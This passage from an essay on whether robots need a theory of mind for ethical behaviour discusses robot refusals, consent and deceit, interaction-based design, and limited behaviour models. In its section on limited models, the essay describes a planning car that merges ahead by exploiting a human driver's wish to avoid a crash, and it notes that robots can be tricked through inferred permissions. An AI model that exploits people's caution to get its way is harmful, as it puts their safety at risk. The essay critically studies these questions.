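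Still, a simpler robot could keep Briggs's rule without judging anyone. It would leave the red tower alone until the owner released it in person, and obey every other order. With a good enough model of how towers fall, it would never break the rule and never stop working. But it would also refuse when the owner really had given the tower away. That hardly matters for soda cans, but it could matter a lot for a robot guarding a medicine cabinet in an emergency. Briggs's example therefore shows that a robot needs a model of minds to follow rules flexibly, but not that it needs one to follow them at all.

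### How people respond to a refusal

*Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments that used the tower task with people. Participants met a Nao robot as it was finishing a red tower, then told it which towers to knock down. It obeyed until they chose the red one. Then it protested, and if they insisted, it began to show distress. It complied after three repeated requests.

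Nearly everyone who chose the red tower while others remained switched to another tower when the robot protested. Those who returned to the red tower usually repeated the order, but between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot stopped refusing. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, so the results show that people take a robot's objections seriously but don't show whether a robot can work out when to object.

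A robot that refuses a request also has to decide how harshly to word its refusal. In another experiment, 58 people watched videos in which a player, while an opponent was out of the room, either asked the robot for a hint about how to win or told it to check the opponent's wallet for money. The robot either asked whether the player should be making such a request or rebuked the player. Participants found the rebuke too harsh a response to the request for a hint. There was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild a response to the request about the wallet.

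Briggs and colleagues add that the robot may need to consider whether the person knew that the request was wrong. They draw on a theory by Bertram Malle and others that people blame someone for causing harm if she did it intentionally, or if she could and should have prevented it. When the act was intentional, the amount of blame depends on her reasons. A robot can refuse an order without knowing any of this, but it can't tell whether the person deserves a gentle reminder or a rebuke.

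### Rules that refer to minds

Many important fixed rules refer to mental states. For example, a rule might forbid a care robot to lift a patient without her consent. If she nods because she thinks the robot is offering her tea, she has not consented. The robot could require a set phrase or a signature, but a confused patient can say the phrase or sign the form without understanding it.

Consent can also come from someone who has no right to give it. In one of Briggs and colleagues' examples, a contractor asks a robot for another plank and the robot rips one off the neighbour's fence. They suggest that the robot could have inferred permission if the contractor had asked for a plank from that fence. A dishonest contractor could exploit that assumption, as the operator exploited GI-2.

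A rule against deceit has a similar difficulty, because deceiving someone means trying to give her a false belief. A robot could avoid false statements without modelling anybody, but Walter could still mislead the woman with a true one. If the ball is under the middle cup, Walter could tell her that the left cup has won the last two games. To recognise this as deceit, Walter would have to predict what she will conclude.

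Whether someone is to blame depends on their mental state, since the same arm movement can be an accident or an assault. *On How to Build a Moral Machine* extends a computer model of mindreading to explain people's intuitions about who is responsible for causing something. Its preliminary results fit the idea that a machine without such a model would often disagree with people about blame.

A designer could avoid these problems by giving the robot only rules about physical facts, such as "never strike anyone", though such rules would suit a robot lawnmower better than a robot nurse.

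### Harms that don't depend on what people think

The second premise is too broad. Boiling water burns people whatever they believe or prefer. To prevent harms like this, a kitchen robot mainly needs to know how pans spill and how heat injures skin, so it can learn to keep pans away from the edge of the stove without a theory of mind.

What people find comfortable also depends partly on their bodies. The nursing robot RIBA may need only its model of the patient's body to choose where to put its arms. But if a patient wants to stay in bed because her daughter is about to visit, lifting her is wrong even if the lift is comfortable, and a model of her body would not represent what she wants.

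### Understanding people by interacting with them

Jung challenges the third premise, arguing that robotics has relied too heavily on theory of mind. He identifies three assumptions behind this reliance:

- "inside-out": behaviour gets its meaning from the hidden mental state that caused it;
- "mentalizing": understanding someone means inferring that state, as opposed to interacting with her;
- "sufficiency": the behaviour and its context already contain everything an onlooker needs to interpret it.

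Jung's alternative draws partly on sociologists' studies of conversation. On this view, a raised hand in a corridor becomes a greeting when the other person responds to it as one. People say "thank you" mainly because the situation calls for it, and an observer can explain it without looking for an inner state of gratitude. A robot should therefore treat each of its own actions as a hypothesis about what is going on, and change course if people do not respond as expected. Engineers would concentrate on teaching robots to start an interaction, keep it going and repair it. Jung expects robots built on the assumptions of theory of mind to reach a plateau in the social situations they can handle, but does not dismiss the theory.

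In the shell game, Walter could begin to raise its arm towards the middle cup and watch the woman. If she looks over and moves her hand, Walter finishes the gesture. If she frowns or puts a finger to her lips, it lowers its arm. Walter could learn to do this from examples, without estimating where she thinks the ball is. This approach also has the advantage of avoiding the sufficiency assumption. Her hand may move the same way whether she is mistaken or losing on purpose, but her response to a half-raised arm could quickly show which.

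However, Walter may not get a second chance. The grandmother might lift the cup before Walter sees her reaction, or her grandson might notice the gesture and realise that she is letting him win. A robot can usually test a hypothesis about a conversation with little risk, but not one about someone's rent.

A bigger problem is that an interaction can go smoothly and still harm someone. If Walter points at an empty cup, the woman may smile, thank it and switch, and neither of them will have anything to repair until she has lost. If the operator has palmed the ball, the woman's behaviour will not show that anything is wrong, because she doesn't know. Walter can detect the problem only if it represents what she wants from the game and what she has failed to notice. This is more a limit on how much of the premise Jung's account removes than an error in it, because he is writing mainly about how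 social interaction works, not about ethics.

### Two robots that seem to do without mental states

Jung cites two systems as moves away from inferring mental states. In the first, described in *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 designs gestures for a mobile robot. When told to acknowledge a passer-by without speaking, the model identifies a nod or a smile as a polite response. It then translates that response into actions the robot can perform, such as turning its head and turning on a light strip, and writes the code. A user can correct the result in ordinary language.

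The researchers compared ten of the system's behaviours, including nodding, following someone and saying "excuse me", with versions made by a professional animator. Viewers liked the gestures that the system had revised after feedback, in some cases more than the animator's. This is good evidence that a robot can be polite without working out what anyone believes. But the viewers only watched video clips, and Jung notes that such systems still interpret a situation as an uninvolved observer would. Greetings are also an easy case, because a friendly nod is appropriate for almost everyone.

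The second system is a driverless car. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, wanted the car to take account of how other drivers would react to it. In simplified notation, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

R_car(*a*, *h*(*a*))

where *h*(*a*) is the driver's response, which the car predicts by finding the response that maximises R_driver. The two R's are the rewards of the car and the driver. A car planning in this way merged in front of a human driver to make her slow down, and backed up slightly at a crossroads to get her to go first. Nobody had programmed these moves as signals.

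Jung presents this as modelling social dynamics rather than internal states. The car does take part in the interaction, as he recommends, rather than only observing it. But it predicts the driver by treating her as a planner with her own reward, which it learns through inverse reinforcement learning. This attributes preferences to her, so it counts as theory of mind in the sense used here. Jung's best example of participation therefore depends on the kind of model he wants robotics to move beyond. The subtitle of a later version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, also refers to "human internal state".

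### Objections to the concept itself

Elmadagli and Renoux (2026), in *Theory of Whose Mind?*, go further than Jung and urge researchers to abandon the concept of theory of mind. They object that psychologists developed the concept largely by describing autistic people as lacking a theory of mind, and that the evidence for this description is poor. They also criticise the false-belief task, partly because autistic children who get better at it do not necessarily get better ratings from parents and teachers for how they cope socially.

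Elmadagli and Renoux's alternative explanation is the "double-empathy problem", the autistic scholar Damian Milton's term for the trouble autistic and non-autistic people have understanding each other. They cite evidence that non-autistic people often misread autistic people's mental states from their body language.

If Walter has learned from mostly non-autistic adults, it might assume that a woman who looks away is ignoring it when she is listening carefully. The same error could make Jung's approach fail, because the robot would try to repair an interaction that was going well.

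But Elmadagli and Renoux "fully agree" that robots need to handle people's false beliefs and perspectives to collaborate with them. They want researchers to study these skills separately, without the label or its history. The third premise still holds despite this criticism if it refers to those skills rather than to a single faculty that some people have and others lack.

### How little might be enough

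Winfield concedes that a robot may not need theory of mind to behave ethically, but thinks predicting people's intentions would make ethical behaviour easier and probably extend its range. This fits Vanderelst and Winfield's view that a robot's model of people need only suit its job. One of their examples is a robot that learned when to approach people acceptably in different social settings. They expect such limited models to be feasible for driverless cars, military robots and even personal assistants.

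There are two ways to keep the model small. A behaviour predictor forecasts what someone will do without representing why. A narrow model represents only a few mental states, chosen for one job.

Knowing more about a person does not always make a robot treat her better. A poster for *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* compares two cars changing lanes. One treats the human driver as a moving obstacle, so it waits and merges behind her. The other models her reward function, predicts that she will brake, and merges in front. Treating her as an obstacle makes the first car slower and more defensive, but arguably more considerate, since the second gets ahead by relying on her wish to avoid a crash.

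A richer model of a person can also fail where a simpler one is safe. A driver looking at her phone wants to avoid a crash, but she won't brake for a car she hasn't seen. A model that includes her preferences but not her awareness would wrongly predict that she will brake. A designer who adds one mental state to a model may therefore have to add another to make it safe.

A behaviour predictor can fail even when its predictions are perfect. Suppose Walter has no model of goals and points at the right cup whenever a player heads for the wrong one, and that players always follow its pointing. As in the earlier example about asking, pointing is worth +10 if the player wants to win and −10 if she wants to lose. The table shows the average result per player for this Walter and for one that knows each player's goal.

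| Share of players heading for the wrong cup who mean to lose | Walter always points | Walter knows the player's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8 | 9 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 |
| 70% | −4 | 3 |

The simple rule achieves most of what is possible where few people lose on purpose, as at a gaming table. Asking every player, at a penalty of 1, would do no better. In a living room full of grandparents and small children, the same rule could be worse than having no robot. Walter's predictions are equally accurate in every row, because the players always go where Walter points. If Walter checked its model only against what people did, it could not detect that it was in the wrong setting.

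A language model can do well on social tasks and still have the same weakness. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) argues that success on such tasks does not show that a system has a coherent and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour. The paper tests GPT-4o directly for such a model, whether or not it resembles the human one, and finds that core features are missing. This partly supports the case for simple predictors, since a system can evidently do well on many social tasks without such a model. But a helper often has to predict what someone will do after it has changed her beliefs, perhaps in a way that its training examples never covered. A system that has learned only which actions usually follow which situations has little basis for predicting what she will do in such a case.

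*Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (2025) similarly warns against treating theory of mind as a single ability, or assuming that a system has it in general because it does well on particular tasks. This makes the question more manageable for a designer, who can ask which mental states a particular robot needs to represent. A shop robot may need to represent whether a customer wants help but not what she believes about the stock. For a robot that gives out medicine, the patient's hopes for next summer may not matter, but it may need to know whether she thinks she has already taken her pills.

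A robot also doesn't always have to use its fullest model. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, argue that the first step in such tasks is to decide whether to use theory of mind at all, and how deeply to reason. Walter could extrapolate a stranger's path in a straight line and reason about her beliefs only when something called for it, such as a large bet, an order that would break a rule, or a player who saw the shuffle clearly and still reached for the wrong cup.

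Engineers can list such signs in advance for a robot that does one job in one place. Outside that job, the robot may not detect that it needs a better model. If Walter's model leaves out the possibility that someone might want to lose, Walter will treat the grandmother's clear view of the cups as another reason to help her win.
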